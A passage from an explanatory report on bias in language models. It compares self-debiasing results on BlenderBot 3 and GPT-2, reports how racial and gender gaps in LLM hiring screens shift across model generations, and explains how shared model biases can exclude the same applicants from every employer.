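Part of that rise may come from smaller samples. The researchers used only a tenth of the prompts in some BlenderBot 3 tests because self-debiasing was slow on that model. Smaller samples make the estimates less certain, so more groups count as possibly disadvantaged even if the model treats them no worse. Human raters also found signs that self-debiasing reduced bias in BlenderBot 3. The test therefore doesn't establish that self-debiasing made the larger model more biased, but it does show that results on GPT-2 may not carry over.

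### Bias in current hiring systems

Even the direction of the bias can differ in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how 14 large language models screen job applicants, using more than 24,000 paired postings per model. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

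A correction designed for an older model could therefore make a newer one less fair. If an expert and anti-expert shifted decisions by two points towards Black applicants, they would nearly eliminate the gap in the 2023 model but widen the gap in the 2024 model to about 2.6 points. Developers need to measure both the size and direction of the gap before they choose a correction, and again when they change models.

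A hiring test that shows no average gap between groups can also miss subtler associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues concluded in a 2025 paper that explicitly unbiased language models still form biased associations. The results of *Aligned but Blind* on race are consistent with this conclusion.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that when language models share biases, some groups are more likely to be shut out of hiring altogether. Testing each company's system separately can miss this. If five employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about 3% of applicants receive five rejections. If all five use models that make identical decisions, 50% do. A bias against one group that looks minor at each employer then excludes the same people everywhere.
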